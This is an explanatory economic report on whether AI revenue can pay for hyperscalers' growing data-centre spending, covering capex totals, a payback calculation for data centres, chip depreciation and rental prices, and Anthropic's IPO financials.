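# Can the returns from AI pay for continued growth in compute investment?

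## How AI revenue and compute spending depend on each other

Artificial intelligence models run on specialised chips, mainly graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which companies install in large numbers in data centres. *Compute* is the processing capacity of these chips, measured either in operations or in the dollar value of chips and buildings. AI companies need compute for *training*, which creates a model by adjusting its internal numbers using huge amounts of data, and for *serving*, or inference, which runs the finished model whenever a customer sends a request.

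A few very large cloud companies, the *hyperscalers*, are building most of the computing capacity for AI. They are chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta, and they are on course to spend well over $700 billion in 2026 on data centres and other long-lived assets. AI does not yet earn nearly that much, so the companies cover the difference with profits from other businesses, debt and new shares. Whether AI's own returns can replace that funding depends on a loop with four steps.

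1. Money buys compute. A hyperscaler orders chips and puts up buildings, or an *AI developer* (a company that trains frontier models and sells access to them, such as OpenAI or Anthropic) signs a contract to rent capacity.
2. Compute yields capability, as the developer trains larger models and runs the experiments that improve them.
3. Capability earns revenue. Customers pay for models that do useful work, by monthly subscription or by the token, the small unit of text in which developers meter use.
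4. Revenue pays for more compute, and the circuit starts again.

This is a feedback loop, and it can speed up or die away depending on how strongly each step affects the next. More compute can also raise revenue without improving capability, because a developer short of chips cannot serve everyone who wants to pay. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it is in this position, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), an analysis of the prospectus that Anthropic published before selling shares to the public.

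The same filing shows two reasons why revenue lags compute spending. First, Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it has to place orders based on revenue it does not yet have. Second, serving customers accounted for less than a third of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. Most of the rest went to training, research and internal use, which earn nothing until a later model sells.

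### One customer's dollar

AI developers sell to customers and rent chips from cloud companies, which buy them from makers such as Nvidia. Nvidia took $107.6 billion from data centres in the third quarter of 2026, about $60.1 billion of it from hyperscalers and the rest from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses, according to the investor site AktienCheck's *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026). In the same quarter, Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, had revenue of $46.0 billion, Microsoft's Azure $33.2 billion and Google Cloud $30.7 billion. Only part of this revenue comes from AI. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) cites an estimate by Synergy Research Group that AI-specific services make up about a third of the cloud market. Unlike the other three hyperscalers, Meta has no public cloud to rent out, as IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft,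 Meta and Oracle* (2026) points out, so it has to earn its return mostly through its own advertising and AI products.

Anthropic's accounts show $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 and $8.95 billion of compute and infrastructure costs, or about 55 cents per dollar of revenue. Roughly 15 of those cents went on serving paying customers. In 2025, compute alone cost more than the company's entire revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Wall Street Journal figures for that year of $7.3 billion of compute against $4.6 billion of revenue, or $1.59 per dollar.

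Suppose (this number is invented) that the cloud company spends 30 of its 55 cents on chips. The developer reports revenue of $1.00, the cloud company $0.55 and the chip maker $0.30. These add up to $1.85 of "AI revenue", although customers spent only $1.00. After paying the next firm in the chain, the developer keeps 45 cents and the cloud company 25 cents. The chip maker keeps its 30 cents, which brings the total to the dollar customers spent. Counting only what final customers pay therefore avoids counting the same money more than once.

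In practice the chip maker gets its 30 cents first, because the cloud company buys the chips before renting them out. During a boom, chip sales therefore far exceed what customers pay for AI in the same year, so Nvidia's revenue is a poor guide to AI revenue.

Synergy's total for the cloud market, $167.7 billion in the third quarter, probably counts some dollars twice because it includes both platform sales by OpenAI and Anthropic and the sales of the clouds that rent them compute. Resale also makes revenue figures harder to compare. When a customer buys Claude through AWS, Azure or Google Cloud, Anthropic books the full price as revenue and the cloud's share as a sales cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. If the cloud keeps 20 cents of a dollar, Anthropic reports $1.00 in revenue, while a developer that booked only its own share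 would report $0.80 for the same sale.

The case is harder when suppliers finance their customer. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and that both, like Microsoft, also sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that business partners including Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft planned to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public offering. Any of that money that Anthropic spends on its partners' chips and data centres returns to them as revenue, without any payment from Anthropic's own customers. Those sales are real, but they are not evidence that the fourth step of the loop works.

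### Accounting and economic terms

The accounting terms come first. Where an example names no company, its figures are made up.

- *Capital expenditure* (capex) is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. A company that pays $60 billion for servers and $2 billion for the year's electricity has capex of $60 billion.
- *Depreciation* spreads that cost over the asset's life. Servers that cost $60 billion and last six years add $10 billion a year to costs.
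- *Cost of capital* is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders demand on the money they supply. At 10%, $60 billion of servers has to earn them $6 billion in the first year.
- *Required revenue* is the yearly revenue that covers depreciation, running costs and the cost of capital. With $4 billion of running costs, the same servers need $10 billion + $4 billion + $6 billion = $20 billion in the first year.
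- *Run rate* is the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. AWS's $45.98 billion quarter gives a run rate of $184 billion, which AWS has not actually earned yet.
- *Gross margin* is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. Anthropic's was about 85% in the first half of 2026 ($16.3 billion less $2.4 billion).
- *Operating margin* is what remains after research, sales and staff as well. In the third quarter Anthropic lost $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion, a margin of about −3%, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.
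- *Free cash flow* is cash from operations minus capex. For Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together, Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, gives $542.9 billion − $556.9 billion = −$14 billion for the first nine months of 2026.
- A *purchase commitment* is a contract to pay later, and it enters costs only as the supplier delivers. Anthropic had $900.9 billion of commitments and leases in November 2026, of which $70.7 billion fell due in the year to September 2027.

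The rest come from economics and from the study of AI progress.

- *Algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability a unit of compute yields. If a better training method reaches the same capability with half the compute, efficiency has doubled.
- *Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Three times the chips and twice the efficiency make six times the effective compute.
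- *Elasticity* is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by one per cent. If a 1% rise in price cuts use by 1.5%, the elasticity of use with respect to price is −1.5.
- The *rebound effect* is the extra use that follows when efficiency makes something cheaper. If each task needs half the compute and people run 50% more tasks, total compute falls by 25% instead of 50%. If they run three times as many, total compute rises by half, and economists speak of the *Jevons paradox*.
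- A *task-based model* is a growth model in which output comes from many tasks, each done by people or by machines. Automation might move machines from 20 tasks in a hundred to 30.
- A *weak link* is a task that is hard to automate and hard to replace, so that it limits total output. If a product takes two hours of coding and two of review, instant coding still leaves two hours, and output per worker can at most double.

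### The scale of the spending

Published capex totals differ, mostly because they count different things. For Amazon's third quarter of 2026, Murugaboopathy's analysis gives $75.9 billion, while Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) gives $78.7 billion, which includes finance leases (long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases). The gap is wider for Microsoft, probably also because of leases. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* cites a Financial Times figure of $45.2 billion, while AktienCheck reports $39.4 billion.

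Sources also differ on how much capex they attribute to AI. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) attributed roughly 75% of the 2026 spending then forecast for five companies to AI, and the rest to ordinary cloud computing and other uses. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) describes all of the four companies' capex as AI-related.

The table below shows the total capex of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta for all purposes, as each company defines it in its headline figures and guidance. The 2025 figure comes from the Financial Times. The companies have described their 2027 capex only in phrases such as "meaningfully more", so that row uses figures from Fitzgerald and from the investor Dan Ives, whose forecast appears in Asianet Newsable's *Dan Ives Sees Cash Flow Rebound In MSFT, META, GOOGL, AMZN*. Neither explains how leases are counted, but a difference of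 a few per cent would not matter much at this scale.

| Year | Combined capex of the four | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about $410 billion | actual spending |
| 2026 | $720–750 billion | company guidance, as summed by Fitzgerald (up to $740 billion) and Business Standard (close to $750 billion) |
| 2027 | about $1 trillion or more | forecasts by Fitzgerald and Ives |

That is growth of around 80% in 2026 and, if the forecasts hold, at least a third more in 2027. Some forecasts for 2027 are higher, mostly because they include more companies. The market researcher TrendForce expects nine firms, four of them Chinese, to spend over $1.5 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts over $1.3 trillion for six companies, the four plus Oracle and SpaceX.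 SpaceX plans to spend about $278 billion in 2027, and Oracle is spending at an annual rate of just over $90 billion, so S&P's total leaves more than $930 billion for the other four. Colette Kress of Nvidia has forecast about $1.3 trillion for the top five, which would put the four nearer $1.2 trillion if the fifth is Oracle.

These are forecasts, several by people with a stake in the outcome (Nvidia sells the chips), and investment could stop sooner than they predict. 52% of fund managers in Bank of America's November survey expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026).

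The four-company total also excludes Oracle, SpaceX and the specialist AI clouds CoreWeave and Nebius. Together they plan to spend about $243 billion, based on figures in AktienCheck's *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), although their financial years do not match the calendar year.

### What "paying off" can mean

People debating whether AI spending pays off often conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether existing assets pay for themselves, whether AI revenue can fund a larger next round of spending, and whether society gains more than investors do.

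Whether existing data centres pay for themselves is a question about money already spent, and an owner can answer it for each one by comparing its lifetime revenue with its required revenue. Recent evidence from Anthropic, which rents compute, looks good. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. But the owners' returns depend on the rent their chips earn in their fourth and fifth years, which is not yet known for the hardware being installed now.

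Funding the next round from AI revenue is a much stiffer test, simply because the next round is bigger. Take a data centre that costs $100 and brings in $30 a year, after running costs, for five years. It returns $150, and most investors would be happy with it. If its owner wants to build $180 worth the following year, though, the $30 covers a sixth of the bill. Every asset in such a business can be sound while the business as a whole lives on outside money, and the faster it grows the more it needs. (How fast is too fast has an exact answer, which depends on the return and on how much of it goes back into compute.)

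Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) finds that Anthropic's finances are currently in good shape, but argues that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the cost of the compute it has promised to buy. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five contracts with the largest stated amounts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered. The company's revenue was running at about $46 billion a year in the second quarter. Alphabet, by contrast, could keep building for some time out of advertising profits and borrowing even if its AI assets never earned back their cost, so continued construction does not show that past construction paid off.

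AI revenue counts only what customers pay, so it leaves out part of society's gain. If a firm would have paid $10 for a piece of work and gets it for $1, it is $9 better off, but no AI company records that $9 as revenue. Competition and lower serving costs shift more of the value to customers. Anthropic, for example, says its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Such savings benefit customers, but they help pay for compute only if customers buy much more.

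Google's search business shows that AI can help users while slowing its provider's revenue growth. Search revenue grew 12% in the third quarter of 2026, down from 17% in the second, and Business Standard attributes the weakness to users reading AI-written overviews instead of the traditional pages of links. Those users presumably got their answers faster, but Alphabet spent heavily to provide the overviews and lost advertising growth as a result. The websites that supply the answers lost too, since users who saw an AI summary clicked through to a link on only 8% of visits. No company's quarterly accounts show the net effect on users, Alphabet and these websites, which could be positive or negative.

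## The revenue a data centre must earn to pay for itself

The owner of a data centre pays for it up front and gets the money back over several years, as rent from customers or as income from products that run on the chips. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, give a simple test of whether that income is large enough. In each year,

AI revenue ≥ capital expenditure ÷ useful life + running costs + cost of capital × invested capital.

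A data centre must earn enough revenue to cover depreciation, running costs and the cost of capital. Running costs include power, cooling, networking, staff and maintenance. The cost of capital applies only to the money still tied up in the assets.

### A billion-dollar example

Suppose a data centre costs $1 billion, with $600 million spent on chips that last five years and $400 million on buildings and power equipment that last fifteen. This split is roughly realistic, since Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that about two thirds of its capital spending in the latest quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly processors. Suppose also that running costs are $100 million a year and the cost of capital is 10%.

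In the first year the owner needs

- $120 million for depreciation of the chips ($600 million ÷ 5),
- $27 million for depreciation of the buildings and power equipment ($400 million ÷ 15),
- $100 million for running costs, and
- $100 million for the return on capital (10% of $1 billion).

That adds up to about $347 million. The sum falls each year as the owner has less capital tied up, and by the fifth year it is $288 million.

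A single level figure is easier to work with. A mortgage works the same way: the borrower pays a constant amount, which covers interest and also repays the loan by the end of the term. For an asset with cost C and a life of n years, at a cost of capital r, the level yearly payment is

C × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n).

This gives $158 million a year for the chips and $53 million a year for the buildings and power equipment. With $100 million of running costs, the data centre must earn about $311 million a year, or 31 cents for every dollar invested. If the chips last only three years, it must earn about $394 million.

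The table below shows other chip lives. It converts yearly revenue into an hourly rent using an invented price of $40,000 per chip, including the chip's share of the server and network. At that price the owner has 15,000 chips, which can supply 131 million chip-hours a year.

| Chip life | Required revenue per year | Rent per chip-hour if every hour sells | Rent per chip-hour if 80% of hours sell |
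|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $394 million | $3.00 | $3.75 |
| 4 years | $342 million | $2.60 | $3.25 |
| 5 years | $311 million | $2.37 | $2.96 |
| 6 years | $290 million | $2.21 | $2.76 |

A lower cost of capital can make up for a shorter chip life. Lowering it from 10% to 7% brings the five-year figure down to about $290 million, about the same reduction as a sixth year of chip life.

The life of the building matters much less than the life of the chips. Microsoft recently raised its estimate for data centres and offices from 15 to 25 years, citing its "operating history and expected use of these assets", CFO Dive reports. ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет* contrasts this with a 2024 Uptime Institute study, which found an average life of 11.3 years. In the example, a 25-year building lowers required revenue to $302 million and an 11.3-year building raises it to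 $319 million. This $17 million difference is smaller than the effect of changing chip life by one year.

### Idle hours and falling rents

Most of the $311 million is due whether or not anyone uses the chips. If only 80% of the hours sell, each of those hours has to bring in a quarter more, as the last column of the table shows. (Idle chips use less electricity, but this makes only a small difference.)

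Delays have a similar effect. In the example, each month that finished equipment sits unused before going into service costs the owner about $18 million, because the chips are ageing and investors still expect their return. Microsoft says it cut the time between delivery and live use of new GPUs in its largest regions by nearly 50% over its last financial year.

A chip can also waste much of its capacity while busy. In *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure*, St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues (2026) studied one peak hour of traffic at Microsoft, where short requests tend to get stuck behind long ones. When they sorted requests by input length and sent each group to separate machines, the same work needed about half as many GPUs. A company that sells tokens could therefore earn its required revenue at a much lower price per token. But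 St. Amant and colleagues point out that the price of a token at any given level of capability keeps falling, so costs have to fall at least as fast to keep returns from falling.

If rents fall over time, an owner must earn more at the start. If they drop by 20% a year, the data centre has to take in $444 million in its first year to be worth as much as one earning a steady $311 million a year for five years. By the fifth year, it takes in $182 million. If rents drop by 10% a year, it has to take in $372 million in the first year.

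The chips would still be worth running after those five years, because $182 million is well above the $100 million of running costs. Revenue would fall below running costs only in the eighth year. An owner short of electricity might replace the chips sooner, though, since newer ones could earn more from the same power supply.

### What company accounts reveal about chip life

Arguments about how long chips last often confuse a chip's *accounting life* with its *economic life*. The accounting life is the number of years over which management chooses to spread the chip's cost. The economic life is how long the chip earns more than it costs to run. Only the economic life affects how much revenue a data centre needs, while the accounting life affects when the cost shows up in reported profit.

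The big buyers have settled on accounting lives of about five or six years. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) collected the figures in the table from the companies' latest annual reports.

| Company | Accounting life of servers | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | six years, some five | some equipment cut from six to five years in January 2025 |
| Meta | five to 5.5 years | most servers raised to 5.5 years in January 2025 |
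| Alphabet | generally six years | none stated |
| Microsoft | two to six years | none stated |
| CoreWeave | six years | raised from five years in January 2023 |

On the same day, Amazon shortened its estimate of its servers' useful life and Meta lengthened its own, which changed their reported profits but not what they had paid for the servers. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attribute the shorter life to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. The change added $1.4 billion to Amazon's depreciation in 2025 and cut its net income by $1.0 billion. Meta's change cut its depreciation by $2.92 billion and added $2.59 billion to its net income.

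Amazon also retired some equipment early, which cost it $920 million in accelerated depreciation in the last quarter of 2024, according to Deep Quarry. That suggests some servers had stopped being worth keeping. But it is weak evidence about AI chips, because the companies do not report GPUs separately from their other servers.

The investor Michael Burry thinks large technology companies depreciate their equipment over too many years. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) reports his estimate that they will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, or $59 billion a year. For comparison, Business Today's *AI boom's hidden bill* puts the combined depreciation of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta at $44.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $178 billion.

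Burry's worry has a precedent in Bitcoin mining. *Depreciation* (DSHR's Blog, 2025) says that mining companies spread the cost of their machines over five years, although newer, more power-efficient models made them uneconomic after an estimated 16 months. If AI chips became uneconomic as quickly, the example data centre would need more than twice as much revenue.

The companies that make and own AI chips, however, say that older chips remain useful and valuable. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, says that A100 chips shipped six years ago still run at full utilisation, according to Blockworks' *Friday charts*. In MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve*, an executive at a specialist AI cloud says that its fleet includes chips it has already fully written off. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta says that Nvidia's newer H100 is worth more than it was a year ago, according to Feeley (2026), in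 *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*.

All of them have an interest in long chip lives. As Rajgopal points out, a chip that still works may have been a bad investment. It may be busy only because its owner accepts a very low price.

### What old chips earn

Rents are better evidence than owners' statements, because renters are spending their own money. The H100 has the longest useful record. Its hourly rent had fallen 60–70% from its 2024 peak, according to Barkr, which tracks resale prices. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts the low for one-year contracts at $1.70 an hour in October 2025. At that price, the example data centre would take in $223 million a year if every chip were rented. The $123 million left after running costs would not cover depreciation, let alone a return for investors.

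At the time, many analysts expected rents to keep falling as Nvidia delivered its newer and more cost-effective Blackwell chips. Instead, demand outran supply, and the one-year rent rose to $2.35 by March 2026. SemiAnalysis found that some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, in some cases through 2028. (SemiAnalysis sells data on this market and helps to arrange deals in it, so it is not a disinterested observer, but it does see actual contracts.)

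Rents were higher still by the autumn. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 an hour for transactions in mid-October and $3.53 for the median advertised price. The gap is a good reason to distrust advertised prices. At $2.74, the example data centre would earn its full 10% return if it rented out 86% of its hours.

Reports on other chips agree that rents have risen but not on how much. In October, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published figures from the data company Ornn. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, they show that rents have risen since January by 160% for the H200 and 35% for the H100. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives increases of 143% and 54% for the same chips, and 9% for the much older A100. The second report's figures may mix two measures, since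 Asianet Newsable gives 9% to 143% as the range by which rents exceeded the level implied by a steady six-year decline.

Some owners are offering old designs on long contracts. SMM's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026) describes an offer in China of H200s for five years at a record rent. Nvidia introduced the H200 in 2024, so the design would be seven years old when the contract ended. In the same region, an owner asked about 15% more per month for a one-year H100 lease than others had asked in August for four to five years. The contracts are not strictly comparable, but one would expect this difference if owners thought the shortage would ease.

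Rents for the oldest chips have not recovered. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) groups advertised rents by the age of the chip. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median rent rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour for chips released since 2024, and from $1.35 to $1.60 for those released from 2020 to 2023. For chips released before 2020, it fell from $1.77 to $1.06. These figures are rough because the mix of listings changes from month to month. Still, a 40% drop during a severe shortage suggests that chips lose much of their value at some point after their sixth year.

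A three-year life therefore looks too short for chips bought in 2022 or 2023, and five or six years looks reasonable. The longer estimate is much less certain for chips bought in 2026. They will be in their fourth and fifth years around 2030, and if supply has caught up with demand by then, customers will have less reason to rent old chips.

High rents in 2026 also benefit someone who bought chips in 2023 more than someone buying now, because scarcity raises the price of new chips as well as the rent on existing ones. SemiAnalysis reports that server makers increased their prices by more than the rising cost of memory chips could explain. If chips cost 20% more in the example, required revenue rises from $311 million to about $343 million, roughly the same increase as if the chips lasted one year less.

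### Why this year's revenue does not match this year's capex

People often judge the AI boom by dividing this year's AI revenue by this year's capex, which greatly understates the return when spending is growing fast. Companies pay for capacity before they finish the buildings, connect the power and install the chips, so today's revenue comes from earlier, smaller spending.

The size of the distortion depends on how fast capex grows and how long the lag is. With growth of 77% a year, close to the hyperscalers' planned rate for 2026, and a lag of 18 months, current capex is

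1.77^1.5 ≈ 2.4

times the capex behind the capacity that is now coming into service.

Suppose a company spent $100 billion a year on the capacity that has just started work, and now spends $235 billion a year. At 31 cents per dollar, the new capacity must earn $31 billion a year to pay for itself. Even if it does, dividing that $31 billion by current capex gives only 13 cents per dollar, which wrongly suggests that the capacity is not earning enough.

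The factor of 2.4 is imprecise because it depends on the lag, and it would be 1.8 with a lag of 12 months or 3.1 with a lag of two years. The lag also differs between assets, since an owner may start a building years before it opens but install chips within weeks of delivery. Singh's *Inside $1.46 trn AI spending spree reshaping the world's biggest tech firms* reports a higher forecast for 2026 capex, $760 billion, which would mean growth of about 85% and a factor of 2.5.

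Depreciation at the four hyperscalers is lagging behind their capex. Singh reports that the value of their property and equipment rose 48% in the year to June 2026. Their depreciation in the second quarter rose only 24%, according to Business Today, because equipment does not start to depreciate until it is ready for use. Capex grew much faster than either figure, so much of the cost has yet to be deducted from reported profits.

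Capex is also an awkward measure because it depends on accounting rules. When Microsoft extended the estimated useful life of its buildings, some of its future leases stopped counting as capex. Fortune (2026) reports that this lowered the company's planned 2026 capex from $190 billion to $175 billion, although its planned spending did not change.

The lag explains why revenue is low compared with current spending, but revenue still may not catch up. If capex stopped growing, the factor would shrink to one within 18 months, and by then all the new capacity would need paying customers.

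### Three earlier estimates

Several well-known estimates give a single figure for the revenue AI needs, which can be compared with rough estimates of AI revenue in 2026. Synergy Research Group's estimate that AI-specific services make up a third of the cloud market implies about $56 billion in the third quarter, or $224 billion a year, including some double counting. Other estimates are much lower. According to a Business Today headline, 85% of hyperscalers' cloud revenue is still unrelated to AI, which would leave about $75 billion a year from AI at the second quarter's rate.

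**Sequoia's $600 billion (2024).** David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia started from the $150 billion a year that he expected Nvidia's sales to reach. He doubled this to include the other costs of data centres, such as buildings and energy. He doubled it again, to $600 billion, so that the companies selling AI to customers could keep half their revenue as gross margin.

This method leaves out chip life and the cost of capital, and it compares a whole year's investment with a single year's revenue. At 31 cents of rent a year per dollar invested, $300 billion of data centres needs about $93 billion a year in rent. Doubling that for the sellers' margin gives about $190 billion a year from customers, for five years. The $600 billion therefore makes more sense as a total over several years than as a yearly bill. Synergy estimates that AI revenue in 2026 is around a third of that $600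 billion. The target has also risen, because Nvidia's data-centre sales reached an annual rate of $430 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and doubling that twice gives $1.7 trillion.

**Bain's $2 trillion.** The consultancy Bain (2025) expected the world to need 200 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030, which would take about $500 billion of capital investment each year. Based on how much of their revenue cloud companies can sustainably invest, Bain concluded that this would require $2 trillion of revenue. It estimated that even if companies moved their entire in-house IT budgets to the cloud and reinvested the likely savings from AI, revenue would still fall $800 billion short.

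The payback condition gives a lower figure than Bain's. To stay the same size, the example data centre must spend $147 million a year replacing worn-out assets, and it needs $311 million of revenue, about 2.1 times as much. At that ratio, $500 billion of yearly capex needs about $1.1 trillion of revenue. Bain's ratio of four to one is higher, probably because a cloud company's revenue also has to pay for software, sales and research. But Bain's spending forecast was far too low. The four largest hyperscalers alone are investing well over $500 billion in 2026, four years earlier than Bain forecast. At Bain's ratio, that spending would require nearly $3 trillion of revenue.

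JPMorgan estimated in 2025 that AI investment through 2030 would need to earn $650 billion of revenue a year to give investors a 10% return. At the example's 31 cents of yearly revenue per dollar invested, $650 billion would support about $2.1 trillion of data centres. If forecasts hold, the four hyperscalers' capex will total about that much from 2025 to 2027, with three more years of spending to follow. JPMorgan must therefore have assumed longer-lived assets or lower running costs than the example does. AI revenue in 2026 is about a third of JPMorgan's $650 billion on Synergy's estimate, and about an eighth on the lower estimate.

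### The bill for 2025 to 2027

The same method gives a more current estimate. The four hyperscalers' capex for 2025 to 2027 totals about $2.1 trillion, using the midpoint of guidance for 2026 and a forecast of $1 trillion for 2027. If AI accounts for three quarters of that, as St. Amant and colleagues report for 2026, the AI share is about $1.6 trillion. At 31 cents a year per dollar of capex, that capacity will need to earn about $500 billion a year once all of it is running, probably by the middle of 2029. If the chips last only three years, it will need to earn about $630 billion a year.

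This is what the data centre owners have to earn. Meta and Alphabet can earn part of it through better advertising, without selling any AI. When an AI developer rents the chips, its customers have to pay more than the rent, because the developer has other costs. If all the owners' revenue came from developers that spent 55% of their own revenue on compute, as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026, the developers' customers would have to pay about $900 billion a year.

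## What AI developers earn on the compute they buy

Until Anthropic filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026, outsiders had to rely on leaked figures to judge whether customers pay AI developers enough to cover the cost of renting chips. Anthropic added third-quarter results on 2 November and listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, becoming the first standalone developer of frontier models to sell shares to the public.

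In its IPO, Anthropic sold shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78, and they closed the first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Together with a private sale to business partners, the offering raised about $107 billion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) values the company at about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, or $1.5 trillion including shares it may still have to issue. The lower figure is 16 times annualized third-quarter revenue, so buyers are counting on a lot more growth.

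### Revenue per dollar of compute

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, while its compute bill slightly less than quadrupled to $8.9 billion. Its operating costs came to about $17.0 billion:

- $2.4 billion for serving paying customers,
- $3.2 billion for sales and marketing, mostly fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude,
- about $9.7 billion for research and development, and
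- about $1.7 billion for everything else.

That left an operating loss of $693 million. The research figure comes from *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), which describes it as computing costs. But the figure is larger than the entire compute bill, so it probably covers all research spending, including staff. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion of compute went to training, research and internal use.

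Anthropic brought in more cash than it spent despite its operating loss, partly because some of its staff's pay is in shares. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports $3.9 billion of cash from operations in the half-year and $482 million of capex. Capex is low because other companies buy most of the chips Anthropic uses, so its free cash flow is weak evidence of whether those chips earn back their cost.

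Revenue per dollar of compute is more informative. It was $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 and still below $0.70 in the last quarter of that year. The table shows later figures. The first-quarter compute cost and operating result are the half-year figures minus the second quarter's.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
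| First | $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion | about $1.40 | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | about $1.71 | −$0.6 billion |

The third-quarter compute cost of $9.9 billion comes from The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). The Hungarian business site Portfolio (2026) puts it at $17.5 billion, but that is Anthropic's total operating expenses for the quarter, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026). It isn't the nine-month compute cost either, because Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that nine-month compute costs rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. Adding $9.9 billion to the first-half compute cost gives the same total.

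Revenue per dollar of compute rose so quickly in early 2026 partly because Anthropic had underestimated demand. Because it orders capacity at least a year ahead, its costs barely changed when customers suddenly wanted more. By the third quarter it was running short and bought $5 billion of capacity on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than multi-year ones. The company gives this as the main reason for its return to an operating loss. (A $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations also mattered. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.)

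Between the first and second quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose by about $3.10 for each extra dollar it spent on compute. Between the second and third, it rose by only about $1.25. Some of the extra compute probably went into models that Anthropic had yet to sell, so the lower figure understates what that compute will eventually earn. Still, a developer deciding whether to buy more compute cares about the revenue from each extra dollar, which the average of $1.71 overstates.

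### The margin on serving

Anthropic's gross margin rose from 12% in the first half of 2025 to 85% in the first half of 2026. DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, 2028’de 70 milyar dolar gelir hedefliyor* (2025) reported a margin of −94% for 2024 and a projection of 77% for 2028. Anthropic has already passed that projection if both figures count costs in the same way.

The 85% serving margin leaves out resellers' fees and the cost of free use of Claude. After resellers' fees and marketing, Anthropic keeps about 66 cents per dollar. Tom's Hardware estimates that free use cost no more than $640 million for the half-year. Including it would lower the serving margin to about 81%.

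Anthropic's division of costs is harder to check because it runs training, research and serving on one shared pool of chips and does not disclose how it splits the cost. If it counted more of that pool as serving, the margin would fall, although total costs would stay the same. Scarce capacity probably raised the margin too, since a company that can't meet demand has little reason to cut prices or leave machines idle.

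Even with these caveats, serving looks clearly profitable. Serving costs would have to more than quadruple before they and sales costs together used up the first half's revenue. Whether Anthropic as a whole makes money depends on what it spends on research and future capacity.

### Why the net loss was $80.7 billion

Anthropic's net loss for the first half was about five times its revenue, but it had little to do with compute. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that $72.4 billion of the loss was a change in the value of convertible notes (loans that the lender can swap for shares) and similar instruments.

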